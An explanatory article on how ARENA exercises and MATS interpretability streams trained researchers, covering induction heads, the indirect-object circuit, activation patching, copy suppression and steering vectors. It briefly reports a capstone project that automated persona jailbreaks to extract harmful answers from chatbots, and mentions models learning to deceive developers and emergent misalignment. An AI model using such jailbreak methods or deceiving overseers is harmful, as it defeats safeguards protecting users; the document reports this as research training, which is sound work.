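# How MATS streams and ARENA trained mechanistic interpretability researchers, 2022 to 2025

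## What mechanistic interpretability is and who could teach it in 2022

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by identifying the computations inside it. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network does its task well. Its developers can read every weight and still not know what method the network uses. Neel Nanda, a researcher who has taught the subject to many newcomers, said on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that the work is like recovering a program's source code from the compiled file that a computer runs.

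Between 2022 and 2025, many people learned mechanistic interpretability through two programmes outside universities. ARENA taught the methods with coding exercises, and MATS had newcomers work on research papers under a mentor. A small mechanism called the induction head is a fair example of what there was to learn.

### The induction head

If a text has mentioned "Neel Nanda" five times and the word "Neel" comes up again, a language model, a network that predicts the next piece of text, will give "Nanda" a high probability. Nanda gave this example in a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*. Counting how often such predictions come true is enough for many purposes, but it doesn't show how the model makes them. The model may have memorized during training that "Nanda" tends to follow "Neel", or it may find the earlier "Neel" in this text and copy whatever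 came next. Both methods predict "Nanda" here, but they would give different answers for a name that never appeared in the training data.

Much of Nanda's case for the field depends on that gap. A future model might behave well because it has the aims its developers intended, or because it learned in training to deceive them. Nanda argued on AXRP that it could be hard to tell which.

Tracing the "Neel Nanda" prediction through a model requires a few terms. Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's initial numbers and the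 outputs of all earlier layers. A model's activations are the values it computes while running on a given text. Unlike its weights, they change with the text.

Attention heads are the components that move information from one token to another. Each layer has several, working in parallel. From the residual stream x at each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, using three weight matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V. The match between the query at position i and the key at an earlier position j sets a share of attention, A_ij, and the shares for each i add up to one. The head then adds up the values in those proportions, multiplies the sum by a fourth matrix and writes the result into the stream at position i:

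output_i = W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

Elhage and colleagues stress that an attention head's two operations are separable. W_Q and W_K determine where the head takes information from, and W_V and W_O determine what information it moves.

Now the difficulty with "Neel Nanda" comes into view. At the second "Neel", a head should attend to the earlier "Nanda", since that is the token to copy. But the head computes the key at "Nanda" from the stream at "Nanda", and nothing there yet records that the token before it was "Neel". One head cannot get round this. Two heads in different layers can. Write the text as A B … A:

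1. A head in an earlier layer, the previous-token head, copies into B's position the information that A came just before.
2. A head in a later layer, the induction head, forms a query at the second A that matches any key meaning "A came just before me". It finds B, copies it, and so raises the probability that the model predicts B.

The two heads together are a circuit, a set of components that carry out an identifiable computation. Elhage and colleagues found this circuit in two-layer, attention-only models. One-layer models cannot form it because they have no earlier layer to do step 1.

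### What it takes to show that a head does this

A picture of where an attention head attends in a familiar passage is easy evidence to produce. Elhage and colleagues show one for the opening of *Harry Potter*, where certain heads attend from one mention of the Dursleys back to the previous one, but they warn that a single well-known paragraph isn't enough to justify much confidence.

A harder test uses random tokens. The researcher generates a meaningless sequence, repeats it, and checks whether the head still works on the second pass, where knowledge of ordinary language can't help. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used this test to define an induction head. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous copy of the current one (prefix matching), and it must raise the probability of the token it attends to (copying). Real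 heads meet this definition to varying degrees. Olsson and colleagues describe a head that helps to translate between English, French and German in a model with 13 billion parameters. It scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying, so whether it counts as an induction head depends a good deal on the threshold one chooses.

Passing the test shows what a head does, but not that the model relies on it. To show that, the researcher has to intervene in the model, most simply by removing the head and running the model without it, which is called ablation. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th, as a rough gauge of how much it gains from context. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all of that gain. Removing most other heads increased it, a result that a beginner could easily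 misread. The score is a difference, and damaging a model's ordinary predictions leaves more for context to supply.

They also changed the architecture of some models by giving each head one extra trainable number, which sets how much of the previous token's key is mixed into each token's key. This mixing does the job of a previous-token head. With the change, one-layer models began to benefit from context in a way they had not without it, and deeper models did so earlier in training.

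Researchers can also interfere with a model by activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run into another to test whether it causes a behaviour. For example, they could run the model on two texts, one of the form A B … A and the other C B … A. The second text contains no particular evidence that B comes next. They then copy the previous-token head's output at B from the first run into the second. If the two-step account is right, the induction head should now attend to B as though A had come before it, and the probability of B should rise. If nothing changes, the account is wrong or incomplete.

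This evidence supports a narrow claim about particular heads better than it supports the broad claim Olsson and colleagues wanted to establish, that induction heads account for most of what large models learn from context. They analysed 34 transformers and more than 50,000 ablations, but ran no ablations on their full-size models. The main evidence for those models is that induction heads appear in the same early stretch of training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, in which the gain from context jumps from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error). They acknowledge that something else could explain the coincidence. Two years later, *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head* (2024) still reported that relatively little was known about why models form several such heads, or how these heads depend on one another.

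Attention heads were also the easiest part of the transformer to understand. The rest is mostly MLP layers, blocks of simple units called neurons that process each token separately. Elhage and colleagues wrote that MLP layers hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and reported much less success in understanding them. Researchers had hoped that each neuron would stand for one feature, meaning a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. This does little harm when the overlapping features seldom occur together. Sparse autoencoders, which became popular after 2022, are meant to undo the overlap. They are small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations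 as a few active features, drawn from a much longer list, that people may be able to interpret.

### Learning this in 2022

There were very few people to learn from. The host of The Inside View recalled a field of about five people, and Nanda replied that by 2023 it had grown to between 30 and 50. A single 2025 review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues), had more than twenty authors from companies, universities and non-profits. University teaching also lagged. *ARENA 2.0*, O'Rourke and McDougall's report on a 2023 bootcamp, says that participants had not encountered the transformer architecture in their undergraduate courses. This evidence comes from a small group and was reported by people with an interest in justifying their own course, but it is believable because the papers on induction heads were barely a year old.

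The other obstacle was that outsiders had good free software for using and training models but very little for examining their internals. Anthropic, the AI company where Nanda had worked on both of those papers, had an internal tool for this called Garcon. Nanda ran into the problem after leaving to do independent research, and wrote TransformerLens in 2022 to address it, borrowing heavily from Garcon's interface. The library loads an open model such as GPT-2, runs it on a text and saves any activation the user wants. The user can also attach a function that edits or replaces an activation while the model runs, so knocking out a head or patching an activation takes a few lines of code.

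This was useful to people without a laboratory because the models could be small. Nanda writes in the TransformerLens documentation that many important open problems need only a small model and a notebook in Colab, a Google service that runs code on a remote machine through the browser. The induction head is the best evidence for that view. Researchers found it in a two-layer toy model, then in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and Nanda told The Inside View that he had seen it in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion. But it is only one case, and a favourable one, because the mechanism consists almost entirely of attention heads.

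Nanda then began writing the missing course materials. In a guide for beginners, Nanda advised them to spend at least a third of their time writing code and set concrete goals, such as building GPT-2 without copying and pasting. When a reader asked how long the basics would take, Nanda guessed 10 to 40 hours for general machine learning and 10 to 20 for building a transformer, but was very unsure of both figures. Nanda also made videos, starting with a three-hour reading of *A Mathematical Framework*, which Nanda recorded in a call booth until three in the morning. Several viewers said the paper had made no sense to them before they watched the video. Later videos were conversations, including *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* with the machine learning teacher Charles Frye.

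The most unusual item was a list of 200 open problems, which Nanda graded by difficulty. The easiest would take a beginner with some preparation a few days to two weeks, and harder ones could fill a two- or three-month internship. The list gave people Nanda didn't know questions worth trying, which normally come from a supervisor. In July 2024 he added a warning that the list was no longer a reliable guide to what was worth doing, partly because it did not discuss sparse autoencoders.

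At least one organisation offered classroom teaching. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation in Berkeley, ran the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in January and August 2022. The first announcement, Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure's *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, described plans for about 20 people and three weeks of teaching. Redwood Research's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* reports that 28 people took part, and it offered about 40 more places for August. Participants worked in pairs for around eight hours a day. They built an image classifier and the language models BERT and GPT-2 from scratch, loaded the original trained weights into their own code, and tried interpretability techniques on the resulting models.

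Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who designed the bootcamp's curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, believed that people learn faster by implementing many small things than by reading papers or replicating them in full, because they discover their mistakes sooner. Redwood hired three of the first participants and three of the teaching assistants. Even if every August place had been filled, the bootcamp would have reached fewer than 70 people that year, all of them already strong programmers. Redwood did not publish the exercises at the time, but later offered them on request and said it had no plans for a third run.

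### Courses and apprenticeships

MLAB was a course, and courses teach known methods through exercises that already have answers. For example, a student can search a two-layer model for induction heads, knock them out and compare the result with a worked solution. An apprenticeship teaches a person to choose and carry out new research, which has no worked solution. The apprentice has to decide whether a question deserves three months, which experiment could prove a favourite explanation wrong, and when to give up. People learn this mostly by doing it next to someone who has done it before. Nanda's list of problems could give readers a question to work on but couldn't supervise them, and Nanda told them that research skill is especially hard to gain without a mentor.

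The distinction between the two is not sharp. MLAB ended with an optional week of projects. In the winter of 2022–23, Redwood Research also ran REMIX, a month-long programme in which newcomers worked in parallel to explain the behaviour of small models, using a method Redwood supplied. Still, the distinction fits the two programmes that later trained the most people in the field.

MATS, the apprenticeship, began in late 2021 as SERI MATS, named after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, and later became ML Alignment and Theory Scholars. It covers AI safety research in general, and each mentor or mentoring team supervises a group of scholars called a stream. According to the 2025 call for applicants *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me*, scholars in Nanda's stream write a paper in pairs, and each pair meets Nanda for an hour and a half a week.

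Callum McDougall founded the course ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator. Its second run opened on 22 May 2023 in London offices that ARENA shared with SERI MATS. O'Rourke and McDougall say that ARENA was modelled on MLAB and a deep learning curriculum by the researcher Jacob Hilton, and that much of the interpretability teaching came from Nanda's open-source material. They hoped that some participants would go on to MATS.

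## The ARENA exercises and London bootcamps

ARENA teaches interpretability by having people rebuild the field's early results in code. In 2023, it spent eight days on the subject. Everyone did the same exercises on four of those days, and participants chose from a longer list on the other four. They had already spent five days on general machine learning, including writing their own version of backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each weight should change during training.

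### From a first transformer to the Mary and John circuit

Learners first build a transformer from scratch and generate text with it. They write the attention calculation line by line, working with the residual stream and the query, key and value matrices as variables in their own code. Then they open a two-layer model in TransformerLens and look for its induction heads.

The exercises then move up to GPT-2 small, a real language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Copying the most frequent name would give "John", so the model needs another method. Across 100,000 such sentences, it rated the correct name as more likely 99.3% of the time.

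Wang and colleagues found three main steps:

1. Duplicate token heads, working at the second "John", detect that this name has appeared before.
2. S-inhibition heads carry that information to the last word, "to", where they steer later heads away from "John" (the S stands for subject).
3. Name mover heads, also working at "to", attend to the name that is left and copy it into the prediction.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Negative name movers lower the right answer's score. Backup name movers do little until a researcher knocks out the regular ones, and then take over the copying. The circuit also includes induction heads, which here help detect that "John" is a repeat. The circuit did well on several of the paper's own tests but failed the hardest ones. It is also not clear exactly which heads belong to the circuit, since the abstract of the 2023 conference version of *Interpretability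 in the Wild* gives the number as 28.

### Working one patching exercise

Activation patching is the simplest way to find which parts of the model matter here. The method below comes from Nanda's TransformerLens notebook, *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, which McDougall used as the starting point for ARENA's exercises on this circuit.

The learner needs two sentences that differ in one word. The clean one is the sentence above, and the corrupted one has "Mary gave a drink to" in its second half, which makes "John" the right answer. A model gives every token a raw score, or logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. The learner measures d, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The model's probability for "Mary" is e^d times its probability for "John".

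The learner runs the clean sentence and saves every activation, then runs the corrupted sentence and records d. Then comes the patch. The learner runs the corrupted sentence again, overwrites one activation with its saved clean value, lets the model finish, and records d once more. The score is the share of the gap that the patch closed:

score = (d_patched − d_corrupted) / (d_clean − d_corrupted)

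A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. Suppose the clean, corrupted and patched values are 3, −3 and 1.5. The score is (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75. (These are round numbers for illustration. Nanda's eight sentences average 3.55 clean and −3.55 corrupted. The two figures mirror each other because the corrupted set is the same eight sentences with each pair swapped.)

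When the learner changed just one activation, the model's odds went from 20 to 1 for "John" to about 4.5 to 1 for "Mary". That activation therefore carries information about which name is right, and later parts of the model use it.

Scores for different activations needn't add up to 1, because the same information passes through several places in turn. A score of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that the activation accounts for 75% of the result. In Nanda's notebook, patching the residual stream at the second name restores nearly the whole answer in early layers, and patching it at "to" does the same in late layers. The information moves from the second name to "to" around layers 7 and 8.

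A high score also doesn't show that the model needs the activation, because another component might supply the same information if this one were missing, as the backup name movers do. Patching between these two sentences also can't detect the parts of the model that determine that a name should come next, because both sentences contain two names and an act of giving.

The score also doesn't identify which later components read the activation. To find them, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which replaces only the signal from one head to a chosen destination. They used it to work backwards from the output, first finding the heads that write directly to it and then the heads that direct those heads' attention.

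### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The circuit exercises explain a model's behavior in terms of whole attention heads. The superposition exercises cover what the numbers inside the model represent, starting with a toy model. The learner trains a tiny network to compress, say, five features into two numbers and then recover the features. If the features seldom occur together, the network learns to store them in superposition.

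Next the learner trains a sparse autoencoder on the toy model's activations to separate the features again. Because the learner put the features there, it's easy to check whether the autoencoder has found them. The exercises then turn to an autoencoder trained on a language model, where success is much harder to judge because nobody has a list of the true features.

McDougall wrote the autoencoder exercises for ARENA's third run. After talking to Nanda and others in MATS interpretability streams, he also released them separately as *Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders*.

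### How McDougall makes an exercise

McDougall starts from working code. For the Mary and John circuit, this was Nanda's notebook, and for superposition, it was a notebook Anthropic published with its paper. McDougall then replicates the main results, usually over one intense weekend, and writes explanatory notes along the way. After that, McDougall splits the replication into tasks, each meant to test one idea.

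Path patching is an example of the splitting. While replicating the paper, McDougall found that the technique had many variants, some of them complicated, so the first task uses the simplest, a path from one head straight to the final residual stream. In the superposition notebook, the calculation of how much of a dimension each feature has to itself was originally inside a plotting function. McDougall thought the idea deserved attention and made the calculation an exercise. Places where McDougall got stuck tend to become hints. Where possible, sections end with a graph or some model output, because that is more satisfying than passing a test.

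This works well for teaching a technique in a day. It also means that most of the research decisions have already been made, by McDougall or in the paper. A learner who gets 0.75 in the patching exercise didn't have to choose the behaviour, the measure or the corrupted sentence, and those choices determine what the number means. Learners mostly practise making such choices in the projects at the end of the bootcamp.

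### The bootcamps

McDougall recalled in a comment on the 2023 report that the first run had only five full-time participants. The second run took place in the MATS London office over six weeks in the summer of 2023. In the exit survey O'Rourke and McDougall describe, up to 16 people answered each question. ARENA then moved to the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office that houses safety organisations, independent researchers and other training programmes. ARENA planned the third run as a four-week course starting in January 2024.

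That run had 11 participants. ARENA took 33 in September 2024, from about 350 applications, and lengthened the course to five weeks. The spring 2025 run had 28 people and the autumn run had 27, bringing the total to roughly 120 people in six runs. Many more used the exercises online. By the time of the 2023 report, over 300 people had joined a Slack group for studying the material, and the exercise site had received more than 2,800 visitors, though some may not have finished any exercises.

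A normal day begins with a lecture of 15 to 60 minutes. Participants then work through the exercises in pairs, sharing the code and talking through each step. They fill in a short form every evening, and ARENA feeds their answers into an algorithm that matches people who work well together. Teaching assistants help pairs that get stuck. One participant in 2025 said that explaining a problem aloud to an assistant was sometimes enough to solve it.

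ARENA found that participants in its May and June 2026 run, the latest of eight so far, disagreed most about pair programming. About ten of the 26 participants criticised the lectures, most often for being rushed, while a similar number praised them. Some reported that they and others got only about halfway through the material in interpretability week.

The course ends with a capstone project, for which participants choose their own question. In 2023, one project examined a maze-solving network to understand how it came to pursue the wrong goal. Another tested whether the activations of GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, could be used to tell whether a statement is true. A third automated the process of prompting chatbots to adopt personas that ignore their safeguards, and obtained harmful answers from GPT-4, Claude 2 and Vicuna 33B across 43 categories of misuse. Several of these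 projects had outside mentors, and some participants continued working on them long after the bootcamp ended.

The third run was meant to end with replications of published papers instead of projects, but projects returned in the fourth run and now last one week. That is enough time to try a question, but rarely enough to realize it was the wrong one and start again. Participants have repeatedly asked for more time.

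### What participants learned

ARENA's main evidence comes from surveys. Participants rate their own competence out of 10 before and after the course, and guess how long they would have needed to learn each week's content alone.

| Run | Participants | Self-rated interpretability, before and after | Guessed weeks to learn the interpretability week alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 4.0, autumn 2024 | 33 | no comparable rating | 3.7 |
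| ARENA 5.0, spring 2025 | 28 | 3.4 to 6.1 | 3.1 |
| ARENA 6.0, autumn 2025 | 27 | 3.7 to 6.1 | 3.5 |
| ARENA 7.0, winter 2026 | 29 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.2 |
| ARENA 8.0, summer 2026 | 26 | 3.7 to 6.3 | 2.4 |

The gains are consistent, and a week of full-time practice very likely taught people something. But the surveys had no control group, and the respondents had all set aside several weeks to study AI safety, so they would probably have learned a fair amount elsewhere.

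The ratings are also hard to interpret because a person's idea of a 4 can change. Some participants in ARENA 6.0 said they had not known at the start how much they didn't know. If so, they rated themselves too highly at first, and the rise from 3.7 to 6.1 understates what they learned. Enjoyment and gratitude could easily have raised the later ratings, which would make the rise overstate what they learned. ARENA tried to check the first ratings in its seventh run by asking people how accurate theirs had been. Roughly equal numbers answered too high, too low and about right, so the answers are little help in correcting the average.

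A smaller problem is that ARENA also gives 3.4 as the starting score elsewhere in the 6.0 report, beside starting scores of 3.2 for reinforcement learning and 3.9 for evaluations. All three match the previous run's results, so someone most likely reused the old text. The gain is then 2.4 points, not 2.7. This hardly changes the overall picture, but it's a reason not to read much into differences of a few tenths between runs.

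The 3.5 weeks is even weaker evidence, because participants were guessing about something they had never tried. In 2024 ARENA asked people to assume they would have its materials, so their answers reflected the value of the teaching and the company, not the exercises. A participant in 2026 questioned the comparison, saying the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, rather than speed. For someone like that, the alternative to one week at ARENA may be never learning the material.

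O'Rourke and McDougall wrote in 2023 that they wanted a measure of learning that did not depend on self-reports. Three years later, ARENA still relied mainly on surveys. It already gives applicants a coding test. A short interpretability test at the start and end of the course would give better evidence of learning than another round of ratings.

In 2023, Nanda's MATS candidates used ARENA's exercises without attending a bootcamp. They worked through the exercises during the training phase, the online weeks in which they learned the basics and competed for places. Six of the 15 in that cohort named ARENA's material among the three resources that had helped them most, according to O'Rourke and McDougall. The candidates could use anything they liked and had a strong reason to choose well, but this evidence, too, comes from a survey that ARENA chose to report.

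### The 2026 exercises

In early 2026, just after its seventh run, ARENA finished its largest expansion of material so far. McDougall wrote a new chapter on alignment science, with five sets of exercises that should each take a day or two. The interpretability chapter gained exercise sets on linear probes (simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations), activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations) and attribution graphs, which trace how features affect one another on the way to an output.

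Some of the new sets teach work by MATS scholars. One follows Anna Soligo and Edward Turner's research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. They produced the effect in models small enough for a learner to train and examine. Another replicates *Thought Anchors*, a method for finding the steps that matter in a model's written reasoning. The learner has the model rewrite one step and continue from there many times, and sees how the rest of the reasoning changes.

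McDougall has also changed the advice on how to study. In earlier versions of the course, the advice was to work without AI coding assistants, because people came to understand the attention calculation by writing it out by hand. McDougall now leans towards advising more people to use language models to move through the material faster, and to pick out the exercises worth doing themselves. Some of these are about noticing when a result is wrong. In the emergent misalignment set, the learner receives a failed attempt to change a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations, and has to work out why it failed.

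## Neel Nanda's MATS stream, other interpretability mentors and their scholars' papers

Applicants to Nanda's MATS stream have to choose their own research question, whereas McDougall sets the questions in ARENA exercises. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, the call for a round that opened in August 2025, Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem and send a write-up of what they had learned. They could spend up to two extra hours on a summary. They could use language models throughout, and Nanda gave them a folder of papers, library code and ARENA tutorials to load into a model.

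The candidates who do best on the task enter a five-week online training phase, where they compete for places in the research phase. For the first three weeks they study part-time, go to talks and try out short projects with one another. They then pair up for a two-week, full-time research sprint, and Nanda awards the places largely on the results.

| | Winter 2023–24 | Round opened in August 2025 (planned) |
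|---|---|---|
| Application task | about 10 hours, at most 16 | about 12 hours, at most 20 |
| Entered the training phase | 30 | about 32 |
| Went on to the research phase | 10 | about 8 |
| Pay during the training phase | $4,800 for some, nothing for others | a stipend for everyone |
| Length of the research phase | about 10 weeks | 12 weeks |

The earlier figures come from MATS's review of that winter's programme. A candidate's chance of getting through the training phase fell from one in three to about one in four. The format then stayed the same. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), a notice on the DMANET mathematics mailing list, again offered five weeks online to about 32 people.

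### What the contest measures, and what it costs

Twelve hours of research can show whether applicants notice a second explanation for their favourite result, which is much more relevant to the job than where they studied. Selecting people this way also gives newcomers a chance. Five of Nanda's eight scholars in the summer 2025 cohort had little previous experience of interpretability, and selection based on past papers would probably have missed them.

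Nanda still calls the assessment "super noisy", and the rejected candidates' later results support this. In the same cohort, Nanda helped eight to ten people who had not won a place to write papers based on their sprint projects, and five found other MATS mentors. At least as many rejected candidates as accepted ones had therefore done work worth writing up. MATS accepts such mistakes because mentors' time is its scarcest resource, and it would rather turn away a strong candidate than admit a weak one.

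Success in the contest also depends on how much free time people have. The task is limited to 20 hours, but applicants can study for as long as they like beforehand. Nanda warns that people with full-time jobs may struggle to fit in the training phase. Most of its events take place between 5 and 8 pm in Britain, which is the middle of the night in much of Asia.

Applicants do the first task unpaid. If a hundred unsuccessful applicants each spend 12 hours on it, they spend 1,200 hours in total, or 30 working weeks. Nanda's defence is that the task is realistic practice, and that some unsuccessful applicants enjoyed it enough to decide on a research career. This seems a fair defence of 12 unpaid hours, but it would be a poor one of the five weeks that some people also did unpaid in winter 2023–24. MATS reports that 24 trainees received a stipend and 15 did not, because money was short. The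 total of 39 matches neither the 30 candidates nor the 44 people present including auditors, who attended without competing, but at least six of the 30 candidates must have been unpaid, since only 24 people received stipends. The stipends offered in 2025 dealt with that problem but not with the stress, which Nanda says some candidates find severe.

There is some evidence that the training phase was worthwhile even for participants who did not win a place. Nanda reports that the median participant rates it at 1.5 to 2.5 times the value of what they would otherwise have done. MATS adds that 14 people chose to audit it in winter 2023–24, knowing they could not win a place, which is good evidence that they valued the teaching. It is little evidence that they valued the two-week sprint that decides who gets in, because they were free to do it and, as far as MATS knows, none did. Jay Bailey, who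 took part a year earlier and was not selected, called the stream demanding and said that it had helped with deciding whether to stay in the field.

### Supervision and "research taste"

Accepted scholars spend little time with Nanda. He supervises eight scholars in four pairs and meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, or six hours in total. In 2023 he supervised nine scholars at once, in the evenings after his job at Google DeepMind, and told The Inside View that about two hours a week per project was producing good research. The median MATS scholar in winter 2023–24 also reported two hours a week of contact with a mentor.

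According to Nanda, this can work because the skills scholars most lack take a long time to learn, but a mentor can quickly supply them. He calls these skills research taste, meaning the judgement behind decisions such as which problem to choose and when to drop it. Practice teaches some other skills quickly, because a bug in the code shows up within minutes and an experiment may give a result the same day. But it can take months to find out that a project was a bad idea, so a beginner sees only a few such outcomes in a year.

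Using this judgement takes almost no time. Suppose two scholars remove an attention head, see no change in the model's answers and conclude that the head does nothing. Someone who remembers the backup name movers in GPT-2 small will immediately ask whether another head has taken over, which may save them two weeks. Nanda advises scholars to predict their mentor's answer before asking for it and, when they are wrong, to work out why. He also warns that he can be blunt and expects people to work independently.

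The judgement scholars borrow from a mentor can be wrong. *A Toy Model of Universality*, one of the first MATS papers and one that Nanda co-wrote, studied small networks trained to combine rearrangements of five objects. It claimed that the networks represented each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplied the matrices. By the time The Inside View interviewed Nanda in 2023, someone had published a rebuttal. He had not yet read it, and said that he and his co-authors might have misunderstood the algorithm the paper was meant to explain.

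By August 2025, Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers. Scholars usually share first authorship in pairs, so 30 papers is roughly one for each person. He also counted 15 papers at top conferences, a number likely to rise because many papers were too recent to have finished peer review. MATS's *Neel Nanda*, a later page about the stream, gives the number of scholars as about 60.

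Of the 33 scholars Nanda listed from four recent cohorts, nine were doing or had just finished a PhD in machine learning, seven were undergraduates and five had been software engineers. The others included two quantitative traders and a neuroscientist. A few scholars were already established researchers. Arthur Conmy and Josh Engels had each published several interpretability papers before joining, so the stream's output partly reflects skills its scholars already had.

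### Other mentors, and the difference between steering and explaining

MATS's other interpretability mentors had quite different interests. Lee Sharkey and Alex Turner supervised scholars in the three cohorts from winter 2022–23 to winter 2023–24, and Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet joined as mentors for the third.

Sharkey researched which parts of a model to study, including the use of sparse autoencoders to find better units than neurons. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) credits two 2023 papers with setting off the wave of work on the method, and Sharkey co-authored one of them. Hoogland and Murfet work on developmental interpretability, which studies how structures form in a model during training. They use singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that relates what a model learns to the geometry of its possible errors.

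Turner worked on steering, changing a model's behaviour by adding to its activations as it runs. Turner's early method subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt, then added the difference while the model processed a new text. MATS says it helped pioneer this approach. When MATS later asked mentors for the biggest effect of their mentoring, one unnamed mentor cited the whole line of work on steering vectors.

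Steering only has to change a model's behaviour, whereas circuit work has to identify the computation that produces it. A researcher can find a vector that makes a model more flattering and still not know, or be wrong about, which attention heads produce flattery and which later layers use the vector. But if adding a vector reliably changes a behaviour, then that direction in the activations affects the behaviour and is a useful place to start looking for an explanation.

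### Explaining one head: "Copy Suppression"

Wang and colleagues had found heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of the correct name. It seemed odd that training would produce them. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied what one of these heads does on ordinary text, not just on sentences about Mary and John. They did the work in the summer 2023 MATS programme, where Nanda was the main supervisor and McDougall, who had previously taught, was a student.

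Their answer is easiest to see with the phrase "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier layers predict "love", a word that has already appeared.
2. The head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes the right word, "war", more likely.

They called this copy suppression. It usually helps, because models tend to copy too readily. In the Mary and John sentences, the right answer is a copied word, so the same mechanism makes the model less likely to predict it.

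Much of the evidence comes directly from the weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the model's vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. For 95.7% of tokens, when the model is predicting the token, the head's query matches that token's key better than any other.

McDougall and colleagues then measured how much of the head's effect this accounts for. They disabled everything the head does except copy suppression, and compared the result with disabling its direct effect completely:

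share explained = 1 − D_kept / D_removed

Here D_removed is the average change in the model's predictions when the head's direct effect is removed, and D_kept is the average change when only copy suppression is kept. The share was 76.9%, meaning that keeping only copy suppression changed the predictions 23.1% as much as removing the head's direct effect did.

They are less sure what makes the head attend to a word. To get 76.9%, they let the head attend normally to any earlier token among the 5% the model was predicting most strongly. A stricter test, which kept only the part of the query that should matter under their theory, recovered less of the effect.

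The result also helps explain why other heads partly compensate when researchers remove the three main name movers. Copy suppression accounts for 39% of this repair, because the negative heads have nothing to suppress once nothing is copying the name. The backup heads account for the rest through a different mechanism, which the paper only partly explains.

These findings cover a single head in a small, old model. McDougall and colleagues found signs of similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and the Pythia models, but did not work out the mechanism there. They also could not explain why training produces such heads, and suggested studying copies of a model saved during training. Hoogland and Murfet study similar questions.

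### Steering a chat model: "Steering Llama 2"

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) tried to make Turner's method more reliable. Turner's version used a single pair of prompts, worked for only some behaviours, and had been tried only on GPT-2 XL. This project also came out of MATS, but from another stream. Panickssery and colleagues thank the MATS team for its support, and two co-authors, Turner and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, were MATS mentors that summer.

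They used hundreds of pairs. Each pair is a multiple-choice question that appears twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows a behaviour and once by the letter of the opposite answer. For example, one question asks whether the model consents to its developers making it use more slang. Saying yes counts as corrigibility, a willingness to be changed. The steering vector is the average difference between the two cases in one layer's residual stream, a_L, at the answer letter:

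v = (1/N) · Σ [a_L(question, matching answer) − a_L(question, opposite answer)]

Both halves of a pair contain the same question, so most of what is specific to that question cancels out. The researchers then add or subtract v at every token after the user's prompt.

They tried seven behaviours and scored each by the probability that the model gave to the matching answer on 50 new questions. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, adding the corrigibility vector raised the score from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the score to 0.45. An instruction to be corrigible gave a score of 0.79 by itself and 0.93 with the vector added, so steering added to the instruction's effect. Steering worked less well for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the score slightly, to 0.60.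 The vectors also affected free-form answers, though GPT-4 did most of the rating, and large multiples of the vectors made the text worse.

The claim that steering does little harm to the model's general abilities is weaker than it looks. Panickssery and colleagues tested this with 570 general-knowledge questions, and the score fell at worst from 0.63 to 0.57. But they had cut each question down to two options, so guessing would score 0.5. Without steering, the model scored only 0.13 above guessing, and in the worst case it lost nearly half of that margin. The worst scores for the other six vectors ranged from 0.58 to 0.61. Steering in the opposite direction raised the score by 0.01 or 0.02 for all but one of the seven behaviours. They also acknowledge that, in their comparison of steering with instructions, prompting alone might have done better if someone had spent longer on the wording.

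The paper appeared in 2024 at ACL, a major conference on language processing, and researchers were still extending its method a year later. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) applied it to Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters, and *Angular Steering* (2025) used rotation to control behaviour. In 2024, scholars in Nanda's stream also published an influential paper on how chat models represent refusal.

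### Two papers from 2025

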